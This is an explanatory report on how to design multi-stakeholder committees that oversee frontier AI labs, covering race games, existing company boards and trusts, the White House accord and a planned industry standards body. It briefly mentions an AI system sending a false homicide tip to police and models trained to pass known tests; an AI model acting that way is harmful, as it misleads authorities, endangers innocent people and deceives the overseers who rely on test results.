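# How to design multi-stakeholder committees that oversee frontier AI companies

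## What is an oversight committee for frontier AI, and why is cooperation hard?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a lab is a company that develops them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An oversight committee is a standing group with a formal mandate to advise one or more labs on safety, check them, or make decisions that bind them. It is multi-stakeholder if its members come from several kinds of interested party, such as the labs themselves, governments, researchers and civil society. A member's constituency is the group that the member represents or was chosen by. An independent member does not depend on the labs that the committee oversees, either financially or for their career.

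Most such committees are still plans. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the labs would fund and the US government would back. Independent technical experts would hold the majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies have since started planning a joint standards body of their own. Other plans are narrower. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that the six companies behind its AI accord would each aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such a committee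 oversees a lab, but it is hardly multi-stakeholder because its members are the company's own directors.

### Two things that "cooperation" can mean

Safety cooperation means that labs all keep to a safety measure that burdens each of them and works better if everyone keeps to it. It differs from agreement among committee members, and either can happen without the other. A committee might vote unanimously for a testing rule that every lab then ignores. Or it might pass the same rule by one vote, after months of angry argument, and see the labs comply because a regulator backs it. Agreement within the committee can even hinder safety cooperation, since the quickest way to get a unanimous vote is to propose something that burdens no one.

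*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists measures that labs could take together: testing each other's models, reporting incidents and near misses to each other, pooling computing power for safety work, and pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. The downsides for a lab presumably differ a lot. Reporting an incident causes some embarrassment, while pausing could make a lab lose its lead. None of these measures requires labs to stop competing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies can agree not to compete by spending less on safety, while still competing in research and development.

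### Two small games

Labs may fail to keep to a measure even when all of them want it in force. Game theory has two standard explanations for this, and they call for different remedies.

In this example, two labs, A and B, can each develop carefully, which here means keeping to the shared measure, or race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a lab overall, including profit, reputation and its own exposure to a disaster. The units are arbitrary, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

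**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

Better information about B's plans would not change A's choice. Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*. Careful development is then worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to A, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Racing is worth 1 more at every value of *p*, so A would still want to race even if it knew for certain that B was being careful. A penalty that lowers a lab's payoff from racing by more than 1 would make careful development the better choice, whatever the other lab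 does.

**Stag hunt**

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Here lab A prefers to be careful if lab B is careful (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and to race if B races (2 rather than 1). There are two stable outcomes: both labs are careful, or both race. They may end up racing, which is worse for both, merely because each expects the other to race.

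A's best choice now depends on *p*, the chance it assigns to B being careful. Careful development is worth 1 + 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so A should be careful if *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.4, racing is worth more (2.4 against 2.2), but at *p* = 0.6, careful development is worth more (2.8 against 2.6). An inspector whom both labs trust can therefore solve the problem without fines if it raises each lab's estimate of the chance that the other will be careful from 0.4 to 0.6.

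*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) makes this argument about states that race towards superintelligence, and calls the stag hunt a "trust dilemma". It adds that checks on whether a rival is holding back can be far from perfect when mutual restraint is much better than a mutual race. In its illustrative payoffs, if the table is read to fit the paper's description, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other state gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. It is less clear how far this applies to labs, because the paper's case rests on dangers such as war between great powers, and a lab's management may give more weight to market share.

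### Which game are the labs in?

Writers disagree about why cooperation on frontier AI is hard. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes it, arguing that racing isn't in the racer's own interest once one counts the added risks. Askell and colleagues treat careful development as a collective action problem between companies, but they say they are analysing the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

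*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most explicit answer to why cooperation is hard, using a mathematical model. Two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. When the leading model gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. The result depends on where the disaster risk (a hazard rate, roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time) lies relative to two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. With *g* = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, values from one of the paper's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

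When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. It is stable for both to race, and also for both to "pace", meaning they advance only as fast as safety does. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In the paper's example, with a hazard of 0.9, a leading firm whose rival always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Above the upper cutoff, it is no longer stable for both firms to race, because a firm gains by holding back for a while even if its rival always races.

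Below the lower cutoff, only racing is stable. Both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so the prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit here either. Game theorists call this a deadlock. The harm falls on everyone else, and the model leaves those losses out of the firms' payoffs. A committee made up only of labs would therefore have no reason to act, which is perhaps the simplest argument for including other people.

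*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates how the case for cooperation depends on the size of the risk. In a single round of the experiment's game, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each, which is a deadlock. Over a whole race, however, the risk of disaster accumulates. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 each, while two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Mutual recklessness therefore becomes the worse outcome once the risk passes about 13 per cent. Two labs in the same race would disagree about whether mutual safety is better if one put the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 30 per cent.

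That seems to me the realistic case, and it's an awkward one.

If an unworried lab has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs and a worried lab has stag-hunt payoffs, the unworried lab races regardless, and the worried lab, knowing this, races too. Better information can't help, because the worried lab is right to expect the other to race. A penalty above 1 for racing, imposed on the unworried lab alone, would be enough to stop the race, provided the worried lab knows about it. Askell and colleagues likewise expect mismatched views of the risk to make cooperation harder, since cautious companies then have good reason to fear that others will exploit their caution.

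Cooperation is easier when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated. Suppose that two labs play for three rounds on average, without knowing which round is the last, and that a careful lab switches permanently to racing once its rival has raced. Two careful labs collect 9 each in total. A lab that races from the start gets 8 and leaves its careful rival with 5, and two racing labs get 6 each. These payoffs have the same order as in a stag hunt, so a lab that trusts its rival to be careful does best by being careful too. But this requires that each lab can see what the other did and that there are further rounds. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make development more like a game that the labs play once.

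### What a committee's powers can change

A committee's powers run from giving advice to issuing orders, and each step acts on a different part of the games.

| Power | What it acts on | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | A lab's estimate of risks and gains | Helps only if the labs had misjudged their own payoffs | Can help both labs to expect care from each other |
| Demand information | A lab's belief about its rival | No help in a single round; makes retaliation possible over many | Can be enough |
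| Delay a release or training run | The gain from getting ahead | Enough if the delay costs any racing lab more than 1 | Lowers the trust that each lab needs |
| Veto a release or training run | Whether racing pays at all | Enough if the veto wipes out more than 1 of the gain | Lowers the trust needed, or removes the need for it |
| Issue binding orders | The price of disobedience | Enough if the expected penalty exceeds 1 | Rarely necessary, but a useful backstop |

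Information is the least demanding of these powers that can change behaviour by itself, and information about a lab's unreleased models matters most. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to cases where a rival's progress becomes visible only after a lag. In their model, pacing fails at low risk and survives at high risk, whatever the lag. At moderate risk, it survives only if the lag stays below a certain limit, because a longer lag lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

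Inspection can also expose secrets. Katzke and Futerman borrow from arms control research the idea that an inspection must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing secrets that weaken the inspected party. For labs, these secrets would be commercial, and the problem is probably worse when competitors sit on the committee. Felstead warns that labs may also avoid working together for fear of antitrust action, even where that fear has little basis. In the stag hunt, if an agreement to be careful carries an expected legal cost of 1.5 for each lab, mutual care is worth 2.5 instead of 4 while a lone racer still gets 3, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

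Under Hassabis's proposal, labs would at first voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the review before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers to start with a federal agency that has statutory power to block unsafe models, TechCentral reported. Both proposals centre on release. A veto at that point denies a lab the sales it hoped to win by racing, but the lab can still train the model and use it internally.

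"Veto" can also mean the power of a single member or constituency to block a committee decision. This power weakens the committee's own veto, because a lab that holds it can block decisions against its own models, leaving the committee with very little control over them.

Binding orders depend on detecting violations. If a lab has an even chance of getting away with a violation, the penalty must exceed 2 for the expected penalty to exceed 1, so a committee that can punish but can't inspect needs much larger fines. Smaller penalties can still help in a stag hunt, where a penalty of 0.5 on racing lowers the confidence each lab needs in the other's cooperation from one half to one quarter.

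It also matters how many labs a committee covers. Suppose a committee can bind lab A but not lab B. In a stag hunt, this may be enough, because B can see that A will be careful and does best by being careful too. In a prisoner's dilemma, B gets a payoff of 4 and A gets 1, so A's management will understandably resist the committee or try to weaken it.

### The design choices, and how little anyone has tested them

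Besides the committee's legal force, its founder has to choose which constituencies get seats and how many of those seats go to independent members. The founder also has to decide what voting rule to use, whether the committee takes issues separately or in packages, in what order it takes them, and which joint project it does first. These other choices don't change the payoffs directly, but they affect whether the committee ever agrees to use its powers and whether labs believe what it tells them.

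Almost no one has studied these choices on AI committees themselves. Fudenberg and Koh's model contains two firms and no committee. A 2024 research agenda on the corporate governance of frontier AI has a section on committee design. According to that section, committees should be able to challenge a company, which takes both inside knowledge and independence, and should have enough authority to stop a deployment or perhaps even a training run. The field was still at an early stage, and most of the rest of the section lists open questions. These include how much technical expertise and proprietary information members need, how independent members can learn enough about a company from colleagues who work there, and how the company should pay them without compromising them. Other questions are which decisions the committee should make and how often it should meet.

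Those questions concern audit, risk and ethics committees inside a single company. The list doesn't cover voting rules, the order in which to take up issues, first projects, or committees that span several competing labs. Evidence on these topics has to come from voting theory, experiments on groups, and oversight bodies in older industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where the technology changes more slowly and regulators have had decades to learn it.

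## What have oversight bodies attached to a single company been able to do?

Some technology companies have set up bodies to question or block their own decisions. These bodies are the closest thing to direct evidence on oversight committees for frontier AI, but there are few of them, and only some have seriously clashed with the company.

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) argues that safety bodies inside a lab will be largely ineffective unless something protects them from its management. Its model is the US Federal Reserve, which is funded by interest from government securities and whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms with protection against dismissal. So far, oversight bodies without control over money, staff and appointments have generally lost serious conflicts, though they may not always. Control over appointments has not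 always been enough either, since the board that suffered the most famous defeat had it.

| Body | Who appoints its members | What it may decide | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external AI council (2019) | Google | Nothing; it could only advise | Google |
| Axon's AI ethics board (until 2022) | Axon | Nothing; it could only advise | Axon |
| OpenAI's board (November 2023) | The sitting directors | Anything, including who runs the company | No one, on paper |
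| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (now) | The board of OpenAI's foundation | Whether to halt a model's release | The foundation's board, by changing the members |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (now) | The sitting trustees | Who fills four of the seven board seats | Founders and employees together, on one reading of the prospectus |
| Meta's Oversight Board (now) | The board itself, after Meta chose its first co-chairs | Whether particular posts stay up | No one on single posts; Meta on everything else |

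### Google, Axon and the OpenAI board of 2023

Google announced an external council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019, with eight members it had chosen. It planned four meetings that year but dissolved the council on 4 April, before any took place, after more than two thousand employees signed a petition against one member. They objected to the views of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, on transgender people and immigration. Because the council never gave any advice, it provides little evidence of what advice can achieve, but it shows how fragile a body is when the company alone picks its members and can dissolve it at will.

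In 2019 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, accepted a recommendation from its board of outside experts to keep face recognition off its cameras. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Then a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and within days of his announcement Smith paused the project. The resignations stopped the project, at least for a while, after the board had failed to persuade the company from within, but those members could not resign a second time.

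OpenAI's board started from a much stronger position. It belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives a day-by-day account of what followed. By the next day, pressure from investors and employees had reportedly led the board to want him back. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, said Altman would lead a new research lab there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. One signatory was Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief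 executive three days earlier. By 22 November Altman was back, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, was on the new board.

The directors had the legal right to choose who ran OpenAI, but they couldn't make anyone work there. Microsoft's job offers made the employees' threat to leave believable, and the crisis put many employees' valuable equity at risk. If the directors had held out, they might have kept full control of the company but lost all but about 30 of its employees.

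It is less clear that the board lost a dispute about safety. According to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, prompted the dismissal. Staff might have reacted differently if the board had named a specific danger, but there is reason to doubt it. Fan and Nguyen note that the people who signed the letter also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety.

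Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School draw a harsher lesson by comparing OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, as reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and divestment by several US states followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business. In Fried's view, the OpenAI board likewise got the opposite of what it wanted, because Altman stayed while the directors and researchers most worried about safety left.

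Fried infers that overseers do better with a power that investors can take away, because the overseers will then avoid pushing too far. That may well make an oversight body last longer, but a body that backs off whenever investors object strongly enough won't stop the release that investors want most.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company but appoints and removes every director. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum with California's attorney general also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is easier to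 use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, which the board used in 2023, because employees are presumably less likely to threaten to quit over a delayed product than over the loss of a chief executive they like.

Fried is unimpressed, and told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board himself and that nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board. Two directors are partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

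The committee also has to find out when something is wrong. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides on release. When Caputo examined an earlier version of this arrangement in 2024, the chief executive also appointed the advisory group's members, who rotated yearly and had no protection against removal. The board therefore learned about dangers from people chosen by the executive it was supposed to check. If that is still so, the usefulness of the committee's right to halt a release depends on those people's willingness to report bad news. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments to the group and that the company set aside money for it that doesn't depend on growth.

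### Anthropic's trust after the share listing

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, with control split between its founders and a trust. It was already a public benefit corporation, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that its leaders wanted more because that legal form lets directors weigh the public interest without making them answer to anyone for how they do it.

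Anthropic's trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it let sitting trustees elect their successors, though the founders helped choose the first ones. The trust holds one special share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. A second special share belongs to Founder LLC and carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The seven founders decide how to use that share by majority, with one vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four founders who agree can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined on those matters. The special voting rights don't shrink when the company issues more shares to raise money, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through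 Founder LLC*, which cites the prospectus.

If the trustees thought a coming release was dangerous, they would have no power to forbid it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they also can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They would have to persuade their four directors to act, or replace them with people who would, and the board majority could then presumably overrule him. This might take longer than the launch schedule allows. It also isn't clear that the board must approve a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate for this.

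If commentators have read the documents correctly, the power to overrule Anthropic's trust has moved from investors to the founders and employees. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, which Fried considered the best feature of the design. After the prospectus came out, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees who aren't founders have their own class of shares, with votes on a limited set of matters. This arrangement would formally give Anthropic's staff some of the power that OpenAI's staff exercised in 2023 by threatening to walk out. Whether it weakens the trust depends on the staff, who could protect the trustees if they worry about safety or help remove them if they mostly want to ship products.

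The trust also doesn't control Anthropic's money, though the company may be less exposed to pressure from its investors than OpenAI was. According to Mowshowitz's account of the filing, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. The cash would let Anthropic stick with an unpopular safety decision for some time, but the commitments limit how long it could sustain a costly one.

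The founders' special share will lapse once most of them have left. The board will then split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from that point. He sees the trust as a body for good governance in general, with no particular focus on AI safety. The trust has had no public conflict with management so far, so we can't tell from its record who is right about it.

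### What Meta's Oversight Board has won

Meta's Oversight Board, which the company launched in 2019, makes binding decisions on whether particular posts stay on its platforms. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of its members, describes what they think made it work. In their view, the company must not be able to take back the board's funding or punish members for decisions it dislikes, and the board must control its own membership. The board should judge by standards that the company can't rewrite when convenient, which in its case means international human rights law. It should also publish its reasoning, and the company should have to respond publicly to its recommendations. By the members' count, the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and Meta has adopted about three quarters of the recommendations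 in whole or in part.

They judge Anthropic's trust by the same standard and conclude that it falls short. When they wrote in July 2026, its governing agreement was not public and its trustees served terms of only one year. They would prefer fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause.

Critics have long replied that the board's binding power covers the wrong things. The board can order Meta to restore or remove a post, but not to change how its algorithms rank posts or how it earns money. In 2023 Meta obeyed the board's order to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, but refused its non-binding recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and looser rules on hateful speech. In April the board complained that Meta had acted hastily,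 but it had no power to stop the changes.

The adoption rate of three quarters is also hard to interpret, because it includes partial adoption and gives trivial recommendations the same weight as expensive ones. A bigger problem for designing a committee for AI labs is that obeying a ruling on a single post costs Meta almost nothing. Yoshino and Lemos grant that moderating content differs from governing AI, but believe that the principles for constraining a powerful company carry over. That seems fair for funding, terms of office and published reasons, but it is much less certain that a company that obeys 200 cheap rulings would obey one that costs it billions.

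### What other developers have promised

Most AI developers commit to much less than OpenAI or Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety policies that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Its 65 weighted criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a policy could score from 0 per cent, if it didn't mention the matter, to 100 per cent. One researcher drafted the scores on governance and two others reviewed them for consistency. The companies' overall scores range from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18.

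OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90 per cent for oversight by a board risk committee, Anthropic scored 25, and the other nine companies scored 10 or less. A separate criterion covered having an additional oversight body outside the board. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its trust, Google DeepMind scored 10 for a vague reference to governance bodies, and the other ten scored zero.

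These figures measure what companies wrote down. Naver earned its 90 per cent with a passage saying that the board or its risk committee makes the final decision, although its policy scores only 10 per cent overall. A company could score just as well with a committee that never meets, or score badly because it hasn't published its strong practices. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that reasonable people could score the same passage differently. Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic's are based on its May 2025 policy, and its board has since set up a safety and risk committee. The members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

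### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, which commits each company to four layers of control. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes them as follows:

1. Controls during training and deployment track risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
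2. Internal teams check that this monitoring works and fix what doesn't.
3. Outside auditors assess independently whether the controls and the monitoring function properly.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the internal and external audit reports and enforces repairs.

Each layer checks the ones before it, so the committee depends heavily on the audits, but the companies' own policies were weak on auditing. Seven of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero on internal audit, and none included a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The committee's task is also narrow. Like a bank's audit committee, it makes sure that the company's controls function, and Baker Botts mentions no power to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

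Independence is also difficult because shareholders elect the directors who would sit on the committee. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and could replace directors who challenged him too much. The accord may allow more independence from the board. Companies can place the committee "within or alongside" it, according to Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026).

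The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". The clearest sign of progress since then is a target, reported by CNA, for each company's committee to meet by the end of January 2027. The accord probably changes little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have committees that could do the job. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia would have to do more to comply, since their policies were all among the nine that scored 10 per cent or less on board oversight.

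Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. Even without such a law, a company that publicly promised a committee and never formed one might conceivably face a deception claim from the Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

### Does a body without these powers always lose?

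Axon's ethics board is the clearest case against the claim. It had no say over money, staff or appointments, and the company still paused the drones. But an AI lab might resist for longer. The drone was one of many product ideas at Axon, while a lab's next model is most of its business, so the lab would tolerate a lot of bad publicity to release it.

The public record also leaves out conflicts that ended quietly. Outsiders may never hear that a chief executive dropped a plan because he expected the safety committee to object, or that a committee softened an objection because it expected to lose. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, says it's hard to know how well these companies are governed because they don't have to publish much. The famous fights are the ones that neither side was willing to settle in private, and they probably make oversight bodies look weaker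 than they are in ordinary disagreements.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring suggests that overseers can also gain power when a company wants something from them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not control OpenAI's payroll or choose its directors, but they could set conditions because the company wanted to restructure without a legal challenge from them. Under earlier plans, the non-profit would mostly have handed out charitable grants, with little meaningful control over the business. Aprill thinks the final settlement protects the mission better than that. Fried expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms if its structure hurts a future share sale, but it would have to get their agreement. Axon did not need permission to overrule its ethics board.

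## Which bodies already bring several labs together, and who runs them?

Labs already meet in bodies that none of them owns. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of labs that works on safety. The Partnership on AI includes technology companies, charities, universities and news organisations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would write safety standards for the industry. The European Union has two public bodies that advise on its AI Act: an Advisory Forum of interested parties and a scientific panel of experts without ties to AI developers. None of these five bodies can stop a release by itself.

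| Body | Members | Who fills the seats | Funding | Voting rule | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Member companies send representatives to its board | Member companies | None in its founding announcement | Shares research and good practice; can't bind members |
| Partnership on AI | Companies, charities, universities, media | Directors from companies and non-profits | Companies and philanthropic grants | None announced for its policy committee | Publishes voluntary guidance |
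| Standards Authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to start with | Not announced | Mostly industry, if it follows Hassabis's proposal | Not announced | Reportedly sets standards and certifies auditors; enforcement undefined |
| EU Advisory Forum | 174 appointees, plus EU agencies and standards organisations | The European Commission appoints; members elect two co-chairs | Public | Its own rules of procedure | Gives opinions when asked |
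| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | The European Commission selects | Public | A Commission regulation sets the procedure for alerts | Can formally alert the EU's AI Office to a dangerous model |

### The two existing associations

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to advance safety research and build a public library of good practice, according to their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Amazon and Meta joined later. In July 2026 TechCentral described Elon Musk's xAI as the only major lab still outside. The Forum said at the time of its founding that the founders planned an executive board to lead it and an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds to guide its strategy. Outsiders could therefore comment, but the companies kept control, so a measure that burdened every member would need those companies'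 support.

The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, gave outsiders seats on its main board, but it was less clear who counted as an outsider. One of the first six independent directors, named in January 2017, was Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. He looked independent because OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, although his career depended on a lab.

The Partnership's policy committee, set up in 2023, has weaker ties to the labs. Partnership on AI's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety* lists 19 members and says the Partnership chose them to encourage constructive disagreement. Four work for technology companies (Apple, Hugging Face, IBM and Microsoft), but none works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The committee can debate freely, but for most frontier labs its conclusions are outside advice. The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership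 in 2020, complaining that it had seen no sign that the organisation had changed its corporate members' attitudes. That was one member's impression, and Access Now may have missed changes that companies made privately.

### How the Standards Authority took shape

The plan for a stronger body began on 14 July 2026, when Hassabis proposed a self-regulatory organisation in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A self-regulatory organisation is run or funded by an industry, and sets and enforces rules for its members. The proposed body would classify models as frontier based on their scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would update as models improved. It would exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

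Hassabis promised less independence than some coverage suggested. In his essay, he proposes a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but not the independent majority that TechCentral reported. Three such members on a board of fifteen would fit his wording. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) assumes that the labs would also have seats.

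Within a day, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had backed the proposal, and Musk called it a good starting point for discussions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, under a single US-led system. They disagreed mainly about who should hold the authority.

For a while the US government seemed likely to hold it. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to develop. The new body would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. AI safety would be an unusual responsibility for the SEC, but Fortune explains that it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise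 them. It already does this with FINRA, the brokers' organisation on which Hassabis modelled his proposal.

On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They had wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

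Hassabis signed his proposal and OpenAI confirmed the joint work, but the body's name, its launch date, the absence of government oversight and the account of the failed order all come from unnamed people. So does the report that the working group has considered several well-known figures for chief executive. The Information tagged its article with the names of Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science adviser, among others. The tags don't establish that either is a candidate, and no company has publicly named one.

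As of December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a charter or a board. The target date has not passed, so the plan has not necessarily failed.

The government also retains some role. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House told AI companies that they must report security incidents and repair any harm. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Behind the Curtain* that President Trump had endorsed voluntary oversight only weeks earlier. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* finds that the White House accord of September doesn't specify when the government may step in or with what tools. A lab deciding whether to obey the Standards Authority currently can't find out what would happen if it refused.

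### Should the Authority test models itself?

Hassabis wanted the body to run tests with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. It would at first design the tests in consultation with the AI labs, then build up the staff to write its own and keep them secret. Secrecy matters because a lab that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, and a good score is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. A single tester could also give every lab's model the same test.

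According to Stan, the plan reported in September would instead have the Authority set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. This suggests that the auditors would do at least some of the testing, though the companies haven't explained how the work would be divided.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, want to divide the work further. In their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, they propose three separate functions:

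1. Someone defines what "safe" and "tested" mean, using no money from AI companies.
2. The labs pay for shared testing tools, so that results from different evaluators are comparable.
3. Institutions with a record of serving the public carry out the evaluations. The authors suggest pairing the research institute RAND, which can handle classified work, with a civil rights group.

This is nearly the reverse of Hassabis's design, in which industry would provide most of the funding for the body that writes and runs the tests. Nguyen and colleagues worry about a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, when credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. An evaluator that depends on a lab's fees has a similar reason to be lenient. They also warn that a single body with early access to every lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

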